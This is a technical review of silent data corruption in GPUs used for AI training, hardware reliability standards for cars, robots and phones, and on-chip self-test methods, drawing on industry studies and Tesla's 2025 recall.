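*SDCs in the Wild*, by researchers from ByteDance and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, examines 23 GPUs that silently computed wrong results. Ten failed offline tests based on production workloads, and the other 13 disrupted real training jobs.

The symptoms often looked like software bugs. In one job, a GPU corrupted a calculation that set the size of a memory buffer. The program crashed several lines later, at a point where the code was correct. In another case, engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in the first two runs but not in the next two, and four of the remaining six spiked at different steps. A software bug would usually cause a failure at the same point each time, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware.

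Many of the defects affected only certain operations. Four of the 23 GPUs first produced a wrong result in an ordinary matrix multiplication, and the researchers tested these four in six number formats:

| GPU | FP32 | FP64 | bfloat16 | FP16 | TF32 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
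| 3 | correct | wrong | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |

All four GPUs would have passed a stress test that multiplied matrices only in bfloat16 or FP16, the usual 16-bit training formats. The researchers suggest that circuits for 32-bit and 64-bit numbers fail more often because they are larger. Size may be part of the reason, but it does not explain why two of the GPUs also failed with 8-bit integers (INT8).

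Errors can also depend on the input values. In a separate test of three GPUs in FP32, two gave wrong results whatever the size of the values, while the third failed only for values within certain ranges. Its errors averaged less than 0.001, so later calculations could easily mask them.

The researchers also replayed the workload that had exposed each GPU as faulty and counted how often the result was wrong. The error rate ranged from 100% of replays down to 10⁻⁶%, or one in 100 million. At the lowest rate, engineers would need about 300 million replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

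Standard monitoring did not detect the faulty GPUs. Their clock speeds and temperatures looked the same as those of healthy GPUs, and ECC error counts did not correlate with the wrong results.

### Ageing or an old defect?

Burn-in before deployment caught 25% of the defective GPUs. Another 25% first miscalculated within two months of deployment, 10% within six months, and 40% after around a year. The researchers conclude that the cause is cumulative wear rather than manufacturing defects.

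The GPU vendor attributes the errors to resistance drift, in which heavy computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the arithmetic circuits. This is plausible because higher resistance slows signals, as threshold drift does, but the study reports no resistance measurements to confirm it. Error rates typically rose once a GPU had started to miscalculate, which is better evidence of wear.

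The dates are harder to interpret because they record when somebody first noticed an error. A GPU that fails only with one operation and a narrow range of values could have had the defect from the start, without anyone noticing until a job used that combination. The percentages also don't account for how many GPUs had reached each age or how closely engineers were checking them. A cluster of cases at around one year could equally be due to wear or a change in workload or testing.

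In *Special Session*, Angione, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) put more weight on manufacturing, attributing permanent faults of this kind primarily to defects that factory tests missed. They also cite studies that link silent corruption to small delay faults, which make a signal slightly late. Either cause can make a signal late, so the errors alone aren't enough to tell which is responsible. Running the same demanding workloads on each GPU on its first day and every few months afterward would show which GPUs had changed.

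### Eighteen incidents in 35 million GPU-hours

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a second ByteDance project, which may include some of the same GPUs as the first. The project's software checked calculations while training jobs ran. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure, such as an unexpected NaN in the loss.

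The rate of faulty GPUs was therefore

13 ÷ 35,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 370 per billion GPU-hours

At this rate, about 0.3% of GPUs would turn out to be faulty in a year, and a job on 16,384 GPUs would encounter a new faulty one about once a week. The estimate is based on only 13 faulty GPUs, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 200 to 640 per billion GPU-hours.

The rate probably fell during the deployment, with 13 of the incidents in the first half and five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of faulty GPUs. If they are right, the figure of 370 partly reflects GPUs that were already defective when the checks began. The evidence for a decline is modest, though, because even at a constant rate, 18 independent incidents would split at least this unevenly about 10% of the time.

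Salpekar and colleagues list 678 interruptions in Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs, a rate of 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, this implies about 57 million GPU-hours. Seven servers caused the numerical errors and silent corruption, which works out to about 120 servers per billion GPU-hours, roughly a third of ByteDance's rate.

Most of that gap may come from how the two companies looked for errors. Meta investigated only after a NaN or a poor model evaluation, whereas ByteDance also found errors that had no visible effect. ByteDance's three visible incidents amount to about 90 per billion GPU-hours, which is close to Meta's figure, although both rates are based on very few incidents.

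Even visible errors can be hard to trace. In one of Meta's cases, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. Engineers had to work out which server held those parameters before they could find the faulty machine. Such investigations took several hours to several days.

### What the faulty GPUs did

Lei and colleagues traced one fault to the matrix circuits in one of a GPU's many execution units. The same unit's ordinary vector circuits gave correct results for the same inputs. The faulty matrix instruction took bfloat16 inputs, so errors can occur in that format too, despite the results for the four GPUs in the table above. When the GPU multiplied two matrices, the errors in the output formed a regular pattern, mostly in groups of four neighbouring values. Tung and colleagues' simulated faults also produced regular patterns.

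Another GPU was much less consistent. The team trained a small language model on it 50 times with identical settings, and the loss diverged in only one run. They then repeated the suspect matrix multiplication 920,000 times and saw three different wrong answers. The correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU sometimes returned a number near zero, a large number with the opposite sign, or infinity. (The paper estimates an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹. Three errors in 920,000 runs would be at least 3 × 10⁻⁶ per run, so the estimate presumably refers to individual output values.)

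One incident began in the high-bandwidth memory. A GPU saved a 32-bit number during the forward pass of training and read it back during the backward pass with one bit flipped. ECC neither corrected nor reported the error. Lei and colleagues suspect that ECC failed. The bit may also have flipped while ECC wasn't protecting it, for example before the memory calculated the check bits or after it had verified them. *SDCs in the Wild* rules out memory as a source of its cases because ECC protects it, but this incident shows that ECC doesn't always do so.

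### Training models on known bad machines

Fleet records rarely show what would have happened to a model without the fault. To find out, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment at Harvard and Amazon, described in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's stress tests because of silent corruption, paired each with a healthy one, and trained the same model on the same data on both. They fixed the order of all operations and confirmed that healthy servers gave identical results, so they could attribute any difference to the defective server.

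The study measured the errors at three levels. For individual calculations, it compared the output of each block of the network with the correct values and replaced any wrong ones before the next block used them. For a whole training step, it compared the gradients, then reset the defective server's weights to the correct ones. Finally, it let the errors accumulate across training steps.

The table shows five of the 15 servers. The first two columns of results come from training a model from scratch. The last comes from fine-tuning Mistral 7B on CosmosQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

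| Server | Wrong values in attention outputs (forward pass) | Largest gradient error | CosmosQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | none | none | 90.8% |
| 2 | none seen | 0.2% | 90.8% |
| 6 | 2 in a billion | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 7 | 2 in a million | 0.8% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| 11 | 2.9% | 5.1% | 90.6% |

In the worst case, wrong values in a block's output on one server differed from the correct ones by an average factor of more than a trillion. Yet the error in the gradients never exceeded 5.1% of their size on any server.

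When errors accumulated over 2,500 steps of training from scratch, the loss curves of all 15 faulty servers looked the same as those of healthy ones, but the weights drifted steadily away from the correct values. They drifted at similar speeds on most servers, although some servers made millions of times as many errors as others. Ma and colleagues infer that errors only start the divergence and that training itself then widens it.

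A model trained on a defective server can differ from one trained on a healthy server without being worse. On CosmosQA, most models trained on defective servers answered at most about 6% of questions differently from the healthy server's model. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy server changed 6.7% of the answers.

The exception was server 6, where fine-tuning on CosmosQA produced a model that answered no questions correctly. Loss spiked on servers 4, 6 and 7. The models on servers 4 and 7 recovered, but the spike on server 6 came near the end of training, and its model did not. Server 6 had not stood out in the earlier measurements. Its gradient errors had been less than a tenth as large as those of server 11, which produced a normal model. The size of a machine's errors in one workload is therefore a poor guide to the damage it can do in another.

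In *Special Session*, Harish Dixit of Meta argues that AI training does not heal itself after silent corruption, because the same defective chip keeps adding errors and synchronised training passes them to every other chip. He says this can create an "illusion of forward progress" for weeks. Ma and colleagues' results support part of this argument, since the errors did not show in the loss. However, most of their models did make real progress.

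The experiment may understate the danger in some respects. Its pre-training runs were short. The constant comparisons also slowed the servers, which seems to have reduced errors. Server 14 rarely made errors when the researchers compared every block, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they compared only once per step. All the servers had also failed stress tests, so the sample excludes defects that such tests miss.

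However, each model ran entirely on one defective server. In a large job, averaging a defective server's gradients with those from healthy machines could dilute the errors, as it did in Tyagi and colleagues' simulations. But dilution is not always enough. In a ByteDance job on around 10,000 GPUs, Lei and colleagues observed pronounced spikes in the loss and gradients, which disappeared after engineers removed one faulty GPU and resumed training.

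### Do repeatable faults really dominate?

Lei and colleagues could reproduce all 18 incidents on the same GPUs and call the faults permanent. But many were intermittent in the sense used here, because the same calculation on the same GPU usually gave the correct result. The time between errors during training ranged from seconds to days. One GPU with a memory fault passed every offline test immediately after a reboot, but the corruption returned a month later and the diagnostic tool reported the same fault.

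Meta's seven servers point the same way, since one-off errors on healthy chips would have been spread over many more machines.

However, both ByteDance projects were better at finding faults that repeat. In *SDCs in the Wild*, engineers confirmed a GPU as defective only after isolating an error they could reproduce. If a particle strike had caused a single loss spike, the replay would have shown no error and they would not have counted the event.

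Lei and colleagues' software also checked some operations only occasionally, to save time. Checking 1% of them, for example, would give it a 1% chance of catching a one-off error, but a 95% chance of catching a GPU that made 300 errors. The team also replayed whole training tasks at intervals and found no more faulty GPUs, but a replay cannot reveal an error that never recurs.

One part of the software avoided this bias by comparing the results of calculations that training performs twice anyway, so it could catch an error that happened only once. It found 12 of the 18 incidents, and all 12 involved recurring faults. One-off errors were therefore probably not common in the calculations it covered.

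Few one-off errors may have been expected anyway. At the beam-based estimate of 80–120 FIT for Google's Trillium TPU, radiation would cause only three or four silent errors in 35 million hours. Even if the software had missed all of them, repeatable faults would still account for most of the incidents. However, the estimate is for a different chip and covers only radiation. Brief voltage droops on otherwise healthy chips could cause more one-off errors, but no public data show how often they do.

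The count of defective GPUs may be too low as well. Apart from the confirmed incidents, the software issued 21 warnings about unusually large numerical differences. Eleven came from GPUs with reproducible faults. Six came from a single GPU over a month, but offline tests never reproduced its errors. Three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are common, and may have been false alarms or real one-off errors. The software also missed one faulty GPU because the error occurred in a part of the model that it didn't check. The team found that GPU by investigating failed jobs.

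Repeatable faults also do more harm per chip. Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the error undoes the damage from a one-off fault, but a defective GPU left in the job can corrupt the restarted run too.

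## Reliability in cars, robots and phones

A data-centre operator can remove a GPU that starts to miscalculate and spend days testing it. Cars, robots and phones usually depend on a single main computer that has to keep working wherever it is, through cold, vibration and sometimes falls. There are few public records of how these computers fail. Most published figures are specifications for what a part should withstand, not measurements of how often it breaks.

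### Operating conditions

Over a 15-year life, a car with a combustion engine is powered for only 8,000 to 12,000 hours, according to Webber, Eller and colleagues at Texas Instruments and Bosch. Electric cars also power some of their chips while charging. Semiconductor Engineering's *Automotive Electronics Reliability Requires In-Field Silicon Monitoring* estimates about 40,000 hours for an electric car and 130,000 for a robotaxi. Gromala (2025) reports in *Enabling EU Leadership in automotive ECU for future Autonomous Driving* that Bosch faces requirements of up to 131,400 hours for future car computers, or 15 years of continuous operation. A phone is on almost all the time and passes 12,000 hours in about 16 months, although its neural processor is idle for most of that time.

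A chip can wear more in fewer hours if it runs hotter. Webber and colleagues report that a combustion car's profile is harsher than an electric passenger car's, despite having fewer hours, because the engine heats nearby chips. Monolithic Power Systems' *Automotive Electronics Reliability Testing Starts and Ends with the Mission Profile* gives a typical profile with 45,000 active and 86,400 passive hours. The chip's junction temperature reaches 100 °C or more for 7% of these hours. At an activation energy of 0.7 eV, that 7% causes about 60% of the heat-related wear, while the passive hours cause about 2%.

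The table compares typical conditions. The car's temperature range comes from NASA's summary of AEC-Q100, the car industry's qualification standard for chips, and the car's daily cycles come from an example in the same standard. The robot's temperature and vibration figures are for one rugged AI computer, ARBOR Technology's *AEC 8000 Series*, whose name is unrelated to AEC-Q100.

| | Car | Mobile robot | Phone |
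|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | −40 °C to between 85 and 150 °C, depending on grade | −25 to 50 °C, with a fan | 0 to 35 °C for iPhones |
| Daily temperature cycles | 10, averaging 76 °C | No standard profile | No standard profile |
| Vibration | 2.8 g for 8 hours per axis (ISO 16750-3, parts on the body) | Military test profile for cargo on trucks | Slight |
| Drops | Not expected | Falls, with no standard profile | 1,500 g for half a millisecond in JEDEC's test |
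| Service life | 15 years, 8,000 to 131,400 powered hours | Varies by maker | A few years, almost always on |
| Cooling | Air, or liquid for powerful computers | Usually a fan or metal plate | Through the case, usually without a fan |
| Repair | Workshop replaces the computer | Owner or maker replaces the module or computer | Usually a new main board |

### What an automotive grade proves

AEC-Q100 grades chips by the air temperature they must tolerate. A computer in the passenger cabin can use a less demanding grade than a controller beside the engine. The grade also determines how severe the manufacturer's temperature cycling tests of the package must be. ASM International lists the tests for grades 2 and 3, and NASA and Monolithic Power Systems list those for the other two grades.

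| Grade | Air temperature in use | Temperature-cycling test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −40 to 150 °C | 2,000 cycles, −55 to 150 °C |
| 1 | −40 to 125 °C | 1,000 cycles, −55 to 150 °C |
| 2 | −40 to 105 °C | 1,000 cycles, −55 to 125 °C |
| 3 | −40 to 85 °C | 500 cycles, −55 to 125 °C |

For the main stress tests, AEC-Q100 requires 231 chips to pass without a failure, the same number as JEDEC's standard for ordinary chips. NASA notes that passing shows, with 90% confidence, that at most 1% of chips would fail the test. In a million cars with one such chip each, 1% would be 10,000 chips. Car makers want far lower rates and rely on process control and screening to achieve them.

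The standard test can also be too short. AEC-Q100's example assumes 12,000 hours of use at an average junction temperature of 87 °C. Reproducing that wear takes 1,393 hours at 125 °C, but the standard test lasts 1,000 hours. Monolithic Power Systems calculates that its 131,400-hour profile requires 5,888 hours of testing. An accelerator that stayed at 85 °C for all 131,400 hours would need about 13,400 hours, or 18 months.

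The example for temperature cycling converts 54,750 cycles of use into 1,034 test cycles, close to the 1,000 in the standard test. However, it uses a fatigue exponent of 4, which suits hard metal alloys. With an exponent of 2, typical for solder, the same use would require about 7,500 test cycles.

Running the tests for longer does not fully solve the problem, because heat speeds up some wear mechanisms more than others. Reproducing 40,000 hours of use at 87 °C would take about 1,800 hours at 125 °C for a mechanism with an activation energy of 1.0 eV, and 11,700 hours for one with 0.4 eV. A test long enough for the second mechanism would therefore cause more than six lifetimes of wear from the first. Chip Scale Review (2020) therefore argues that passing a standard test may no longer be a meaningful design target. Webber and colleagues recommend calculating the wear from each mechanism separately,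 using the conditions the chip will actually face. They warn that the usual method can give false assurance beyond about 20,000 powered hours.

A chip's rated life depends heavily on the assumed conditions. Texas Instruments rates one processor for 100,000 hours at junction temperatures of 0 to 95 °C, but for only 20,000 hours under an automotive profile that reaches 125 °C.

### Boards and cooling in cars

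A chip can pass AEC-Q100 and its solder joints can still crack once it is on a circuit board. AEC-Q104 covers modules that contain several chips, and a test laboratory quoted by DIGITIMES calls it the first automotive specification to define board-level tests. These tests include temperature cycling, drops, cold storage and starting up at a series of temperatures. But Ansys' *Six Steps to Successful Board Level Reliability Testing* says AEC-Q104 gives limited guidance on how severe or long the tests should be, which leads to expensive surprises when suppliers test complete car computers.

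Sharma, van Soestbergen and colleagues at the chip maker NXP developed a package that passed the grade 1 requirements, but the board also mattered. When they soldered versions of the package to boards like those a customer would use, the versions performed differently in temperature cycling, depending on their design and materials.

High power adds further complications. The developer kit for NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Thor car computer draws 350 watts and works only in air temperatures of 0 to 35 °C or 0 to 45 °C, depending on the version. Production computers must work across a much wider range and often use liquid cooling. In *Enhanced AEC Qualification of Groudbreaking 5nm AI Processor with Liquid Cooling*, Chen argues that AEC-Q100 was designed for older air-cooled chips and should account for cooling, changing workloads and actual operating conditions. Chen's team used an extended version of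 the standard to qualify a processor for self-driving cars.

Cooling also affects the choice of package. Gromala compares a package that has a copper lid with one that has a stiffener and a cooler built into the housing, which is meant to put less stress on the chips. Bosch also uses simulations to choose the underfill. Each candidate softens at a temperature between 90 and 145 °C, above which it expands about three times as fast. If the manufacturer chose the wrong underfill, a car computer could get hot enough in normal use to soften it.

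### ISO 26262's hardware targets

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, gives each safety goal an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. A safety goal might be that the car never brakes hard without a reason. For the stricter levels, the standard sets three targets for random hardware faults, which Texas Instruments (2020) lists as follows:

| | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
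|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Rate of dangerous failures | up to 100 FIT | up to 100 FIT | up to 10 FIT |

A single-point fault violates the safety goal by itself, and no safeguard covers it. A residual fault does the same because the safeguard that should catch it misses it. The first metric is the share of the failure rate that belongs to neither group:

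single-point fault metric = 1 − (λ_single + λ_residual) / λ_safety

Here λ_safety is the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware. A latent fault goes unnoticed and does no harm until a second fault occurs. For example, a monitoring circuit may break while the processor it monitors still works. The latent-fault metric is the share of the remaining failure rate that does not come from latent faults.

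The third target limits the absolute rate of dangerous failures. It is mandatory for ASIL C and D but only recommended for ASIL B, according to *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine, 2016).

Suppose an accelerator has a raw failure rate of 500 FIT, all of it safety-related, and its safeguards make 99% of faults safe:

500 FIT × (1 − 0.99) = 5 FIT

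With 99% coverage, a chip with a raw failure rate of 500 FIT has a dangerous rate of 5 FIT, which meets ASIL D's first and third targets. At 98% coverage, the dangerous rate would double to 10 FIT and the chip would miss the 99% target. A chip with a raw rate of 2,000 FIT would need 99.5% coverage to reach 10 FIT. For ASIL B, 90% coverage would be enough for the 500 FIT chip and would leave a dangerous rate of 50 FIT. The FIT limit applies to all the hardware behind a safety goal, so the accelerator shares it with sensors, power supplies and other controllers.

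The 5 FIT figure also leaves out double faults. Suppose undetected faults disable the safeguard at a rate of 50 FIT. Over 12,000 powered hours, the average chance that the safeguard has already failed is about 0.03%, which adds 0.15 FIT of dangerous failures. Over 131,400 hours, the average chance rises to 0.33%, which adds 1.6 FIT. A start-up self-test can find such faults, but it rarely runs on an always-on computer.

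The safe response to a fault depends on whether a person or the car is driving. NVIDIA explains that a driver-assistance system can return control to the driver after a failure, but a more automated car must keep operating until it reaches a safe condition. A fleet of 10,000 always-on cars using the example chip would have about 43 faults a year that the chip's safeguards make safe, and about one dangerous failure every two years. If "safe" means that the computer shuts down, a robotaxi needs a second computer to take over in each of those 43 cases.

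A published failure-rate budget for a car's network chip shows why the standard uses both percentages and an absolute rate. Texas Instruments (2021) gives the chip a raw failure rate of 19.31 FIT, more than half of it from the package. The dangerous failure rate is 3.67 FIT, well within ASIL D's limit, but the single-point fault metric is only 81%, below even ASIL B's 90%. The dangerous rate is low mainly because the chip is simple, and a car maker can raise the coverage with safeguards elsewhere in the system.

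These budgets are calculated rather than based on counts of failures in cars. A worked example from In Compliance Magazine assumes that a check on the motor current in a power-steering system catches 90% of faults, a value from ISO 26262's guidance. The magazine cautions that failure data for components vary widely and that analysts tend to treat related failures as independent.

The budgets also cover only random faults. Texas Instruments classes faults caused by inadequate design or manufacturing as systematic, and ISO 26262 leaves systematic faults out of the calculation. Silent data corruption may come from manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, so the budgets might not include it. ByteDance's checks found faulty GPUs at a rate of about 370 per billion GPU-hours. If a car's accelerator had the same rate, its safeguards would have to catch 97% of those defects to bring them down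 to 10 FIT.

### Tesla's recall of 2025

A different kind of systematic fault led Tesla to recall 239,382 vehicles in January 2025. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-002* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, a reverse current could short-circuit components on the car computer's board when the vehicle powered up. The fault required particular combinations of software and hardware, and cold weather made it more likely. Tesla estimated that 2% of the vehicles, or about 4,800, had the defect.

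On 21 November 2024, Tesla noticed that workshops were replacing more car computers because of shorted power components. Its engineers examined the battery supply, the age of the hardware and the software versions, and traced the fault to particular software releases. On about 18 December, Tesla began sending out an update that changed the power-up sequence, and on 27 December it decided on the recall. By 30 December, it had identified 887 warranty claims and 68 field reports, but knew of no crashes or injuries.

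The update could prevent new short circuits but not repair damaged boards. In January, Tesla promised to replace any computer that had failed or had experienced stress that might lead to failure. In *Rearview Camera Image May Fail/FMVSS 111* (2025), NHTSA asked how Tesla would identify these computers. Tesla's bulletin *Update Vehicle Software or Replace Car Computer* (2025) lists four alerts for technicians to look for, two for the Autopilot computer's electronic fuses and two for the cameras' power supply. In its amended report of April 2025, Tesla said it would replace computers in cars that had set such an alert, and no longer mentioned stress. A weakened board that had not yet triggered an alert would therefore apparently stay in the car.

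The recall officially concerned the loss of the rear-view camera, because US law requires one, but some owners described wider failures. vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11632359* (2024) reproduces a complaint about a one-day-old Model Y that lost its rear camera and parking assistant, after which Autopilot would not turn on and the screen went dead. TruckCodex's *Recall 25V002000* quotes another owner, who lost all the cameras and was told the computer needed replacing. The Autopilot and camera alerts in Tesla's bulletin make a wider loss plausible, though neither complaint proves that the recalled fault was responsible.

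The 887 claims amount to 0.37% of the recalled vehicles. Tesla's reports do not include how long the cars had been in use. If they had been powered for an average of 1,000 hours, the claims would correspond to about 3,700 failures per billion hours, far above any ASIL target. The comparison is not a fair test, however, because those targets exclude systematic faults like this one. The failure rate also varied with the weather and the software version. Component tests were unlikely to find the problem, because it involved the complete board, a particular power-up sequence and cold weather.

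### Modules on moving robots

Many robots use ready-made computer modules. NVIDIA sells its Jetson Thor modules for humanoid robots, among other uses. The processor and memory are soldered to the module, which plugs into a larger carrier board. The plug-in design makes the computer easy to replace, but vibration can damage the connector. Tiny movements wear away the plating on its contacts, and the exposed metal can oxidise and cause intermittent faults. Soldering everything to one board avoids this problem, but a single bad joint may then mean replacing the whole board.

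Manufacturers can strengthen a module without changing the processor. NVIDIA's *Step into the Future of Industrial-Grade Edge AI* describes an industrial version of the Jetson AGX Orin, with underfill and glue at the corners of its packages to protect them in extreme heat and cold. The module also has ECC memory and extended specifications for temperature, operating life, shock and vibration. IGX Thor, an industrial module from NVIDIA's newer Thor generation, has a section of the chip dedicated to safety functions and a separate safety controller on the carrier board.

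Despite these features, Jetson Thor does not have automotive AEC certification, according to NVIDIA's reply to a customer in the NVIDIA Developer Forums thread *AEC Certification for Jetson thor T5000*. The module may still be reliable, but a robot maker cannot assume that it has passed the tests required for a car chip.

Vibration specifications can be a poor match for robots too. The specification for ARBOR's rugged computer cited a US military test that simulates cargo on a truck, and listed the shock test as "to be announced". A legged robot has a different pattern of stress. At two steps a second for eight hours a day, it would take about 21 million steps a year, each of which could jolt the board, and falls would add harder shocks. Predicting how long the solder joints will last would require measuring how strongly each step shakes them.

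There appear to be no public failure rates for AI modules in working robots. Repair records would be most useful if they included operating hours, falls and the part that broke, since a faulty motor, cable or battery can stop a robot while its processor still works.

### Memory on top of the processor in phones

Thin phones have little room on the circuit board, so many manufacturers stack the memory package directly on top of the processor package, which also shortens the connections between them. But the memory then sits above one of the hottest chips in the phone and blocks some of the heat leaving it. The stack also has two layers of solder joints, one between the packages and one between the processor and the board, and bending or dropping the phone strains both.

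A phone without a fan can run its neural processor at full power only until the chip or the case gets too warm. The phone then lowers the clock speed and usually the voltage, which is called thermal throttling. Power is roughly proportional to the clock speed and the square of the voltage, so reducing both by 20% cuts power by nearly half. Throttling limits heat-related wear, and the only effect the user notices is a slower phone.

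Throttling tests measure how much performance a phone loses as it warms up, not how many processors eventually fail. JEDEC's drop test is also limited because it uses a standard board and a fixed shock pulse. In a real phone, the case, battery and screen change how the board bends, and the phone may land on a corner and be dropped again another day.

In 2016, Apple offered repairs for iPhone 6 Plus phones with flickering or unresponsive touchscreens, which it attributed to repeated drops on hard surfaces followed by further stress. The problem concerned touch input, not the processor, and Apple did not say how many phones were affected. Phone makers do not publish failure rates for their neural processors. Repair statistics would also be hard to interpret, because a workshop that replaces the whole main board has little reason to find out which chip or joint failed.

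## What self-test circuits and on-chip sensors catch

Many chips have built-in self-test (BIST) circuits, which apply test patterns to the chip's logic and memory and check the response, and sensors that track temperature and timing as the chip works. These safeguards are good at finding stuck wires and dead memory cells but much worse at finding chips that miscalculate only occasionally. In two studies at ByteDance, standard diagnostics missed most of the faulty GPUs.

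### How a chip tests its own logic

In test mode, switches connect a chip's registers into long scan chains. Test circuits shift bits into each chain until every register holds a chosen value. The logic then runs for one clock cycle and the registers store its outputs, which shift out while the next pattern shifts in. To look for slow paths as well as stuck wires, the test uses two clock pulses in quick succession. The first starts a signal change, and the second checks whether it arrived in time.

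A small shift register can generate the test patterns, so they don't have to be stored. In a three-bit register, every bit moves one place to the right at each clock tick, and the first place receives the exclusive-or of the old second and third bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Starting from 100, the register goes through 010, 101, 110, 111, 011 and 001 and then returns to 100. This sequence includes every three-bit pattern except 000, which would never change. A well-designed 32-bit register produces more than four billion patterns before it repeats.

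Another shift register compresses the responses into a short signature. It follows the same rule but also combines each response bit, again by exclusive-or, with the bit entering its first place. Suppose the logic has inputs A, B and C and calculates (A and B) or C. The table compares a healthy circuit with one in which the output of the "and" gate is stuck at 0:

| Pattern (ABC) | Healthy output | Healthy signature | Faulty output | Faulty signature |
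|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 000 | 0 | 000 |
| 010 | 0 | 000 | 0 | 000 |
| 101 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 110 | 1 | 110 | 0 | 010 |
| 111 | 1 | 011 | 1 | 001 |
| 011 | 1 | 101 | 1 | 000 |
| 001 | 1 | 010 | 1 | 100 |

Only the fourth output differs, but the final signature is 100 instead of 010, so the chip fails the test. A wrong response can produce the right signature by chance, about one time in eight with a three-bit signature and about one time in four billion with a 32-bit one.

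The random test patterns are a bigger weakness. A 20-input AND gate outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1, which happens about once in a million random patterns. A test of 10,000 patterns therefore has only a 1% chance of detecting that the gate's output is stuck at 0. A single unpredictable bit, such as one from uninitialised memory, can also corrupt the signature. Semiconductor Engineering's *In-System/In-Field Testing Using High-Quality Deterministic Test Patterns*, which promotes a competing product from Siemens, notes that the circuits needed to block such bits take up area and slow the chip.

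### Memory self-test and spare rows

Memory self-test writes known values and reads them back in a fixed order. One widely used procedure, March C−, has six steps:

1. Write 0 to every cell.
2. Moving up through the addresses, check that each cell holds 0, then write 1.
3. Moving up again, check for 1, then write 0.
4. Moving down, check for 0, then write 1.
5. Moving down again, check for 1, then write 0.
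6. Check that every cell holds 0.

The test moves in both directions because writing to one cell can disturb another. Suppose that writing 1 to cell 5 also sets cell 4 to 1. On the way up, cell 4 already holds 1 by the time the test reaches cell 5, so the fault changes nothing. On the way down, the test writes 1 to cell 5 and then reads 1 from cell 4, which should still hold 0.

March C− needs ten operations per address. A memory block with a million addresses takes about 10 milliseconds at one operation per nanosecond.

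When the test finds a bad row, the chip can record the row's address in permanent fuses and redirect later accesses to a spare row. A broken column line affects one cell in every row, so repairing it requires a spare column. The chip can't repair a fault that the test misses, and a weak cell that fails only when hot or at low voltage can pass a test run on a cold chip at normal voltage.

### Tests at start-up and shutdown in vehicles

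NVIDIA's *IST* describes Key In-System Test, which runs on the company's DRIVE AGX car computers when the driver switches on the car. A separate microcontroller requests the test through a pin while the main chip starts. A test controller then takes control of the whole chip, fetches patterns from flash memory, tests the logic and memory and stores the results, all without software. After a reboot, software checks the results and passes them to the microcontroller, and the car maker's application determines what happens next.

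NVIDIA aims for coverage above 90% to support ASIL B certification. This is a design goal, not a count of defective chips found in cars. It may also differ from ISO 26262's 90% single-point fault metric, which weights faults by how often they occur. If a permanent fault appears during a drive, this test may not detect it until the next start, and it cannot detect transient faults that are gone by the time it runs.

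NVIDIA's patent *In system test of chips in functional systems* describes the side effects of testing the whole chip. The chip's own temperature sensors are included in the scan test, so external sensors have to guard against overheating. The chip must also hold its pins in safe states so that the test doesn't disturb other components. The patent allows for sending new test patterns over the air, and for changing clock frequencies as the chip ages to expose marginal faults. Shipped products may not use every option it describes.

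Infineon offers separate tests for start-up and shutdown. The start-up test covers only the safety-related registers, about 8–10% of the total, including the logic that compares lockstep processors. Because few registers switch, the chip can test several regions at once. The shutdown test covers all the logic, one region at a time, with a target of 50 milliseconds per region, so a chip with 20 regions would need about a second.

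Both tests have a target of detecting 90% of stuck-at faults, but the start-up test's target applies to a much smaller part of the chip. Neither target covers the slow paths that can cause intermittent errors. Shifting test patterns can disturb the power supply because many registers switch at once, so Infineon can spread each shift over two or four clock pulses.

### Stored patterns for data-centre chips

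Instead of generating random patterns, a chip can use patterns calculated in advance. Software works out which inputs would expose each fault on a list, and the chip reads the compressed patterns from external memory. These patterns detect faults that random ones seldom trigger, such as the stuck gate with 20 inputs, and engineers can replace them when they learn of new defects.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach for Google's data centres. It cites a design that added 1% to both the chip's area and its power, and slowed the chip by 3% when tests ran alongside normal work. Amazon, Intel and NVIDIA have built versions of the approach. *Deterministic in-fleet scan test for a cloud computing platform* (Trock, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2024) describes running such tests on a very large multi-die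 chip at Amazon Web Services, using the same test circuits that the factory uses.

Accelerators suit this method because they contain many identical cores. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerator Testing Depends On DFT Innovations*, a chip can receive one copy of the test patterns, send it to all its cores and compare the results itself. NVIDIA advertises "zero-downtime self-testing" for its Rubin platform in text published by the reseller WWT. There appear to be no public figures for how many defective accelerators any of these tests have found.

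A systolic array can also be tested each time it loads a new block of weights. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) does this with four test inputs, which take four clock cycles. In simulations of an 8 × 8 array, fault coverage rose quickly as the array processed the layers of a neural network, because new weights exercise the multipliers differently. The extra circuits took up 3% of the array's area.

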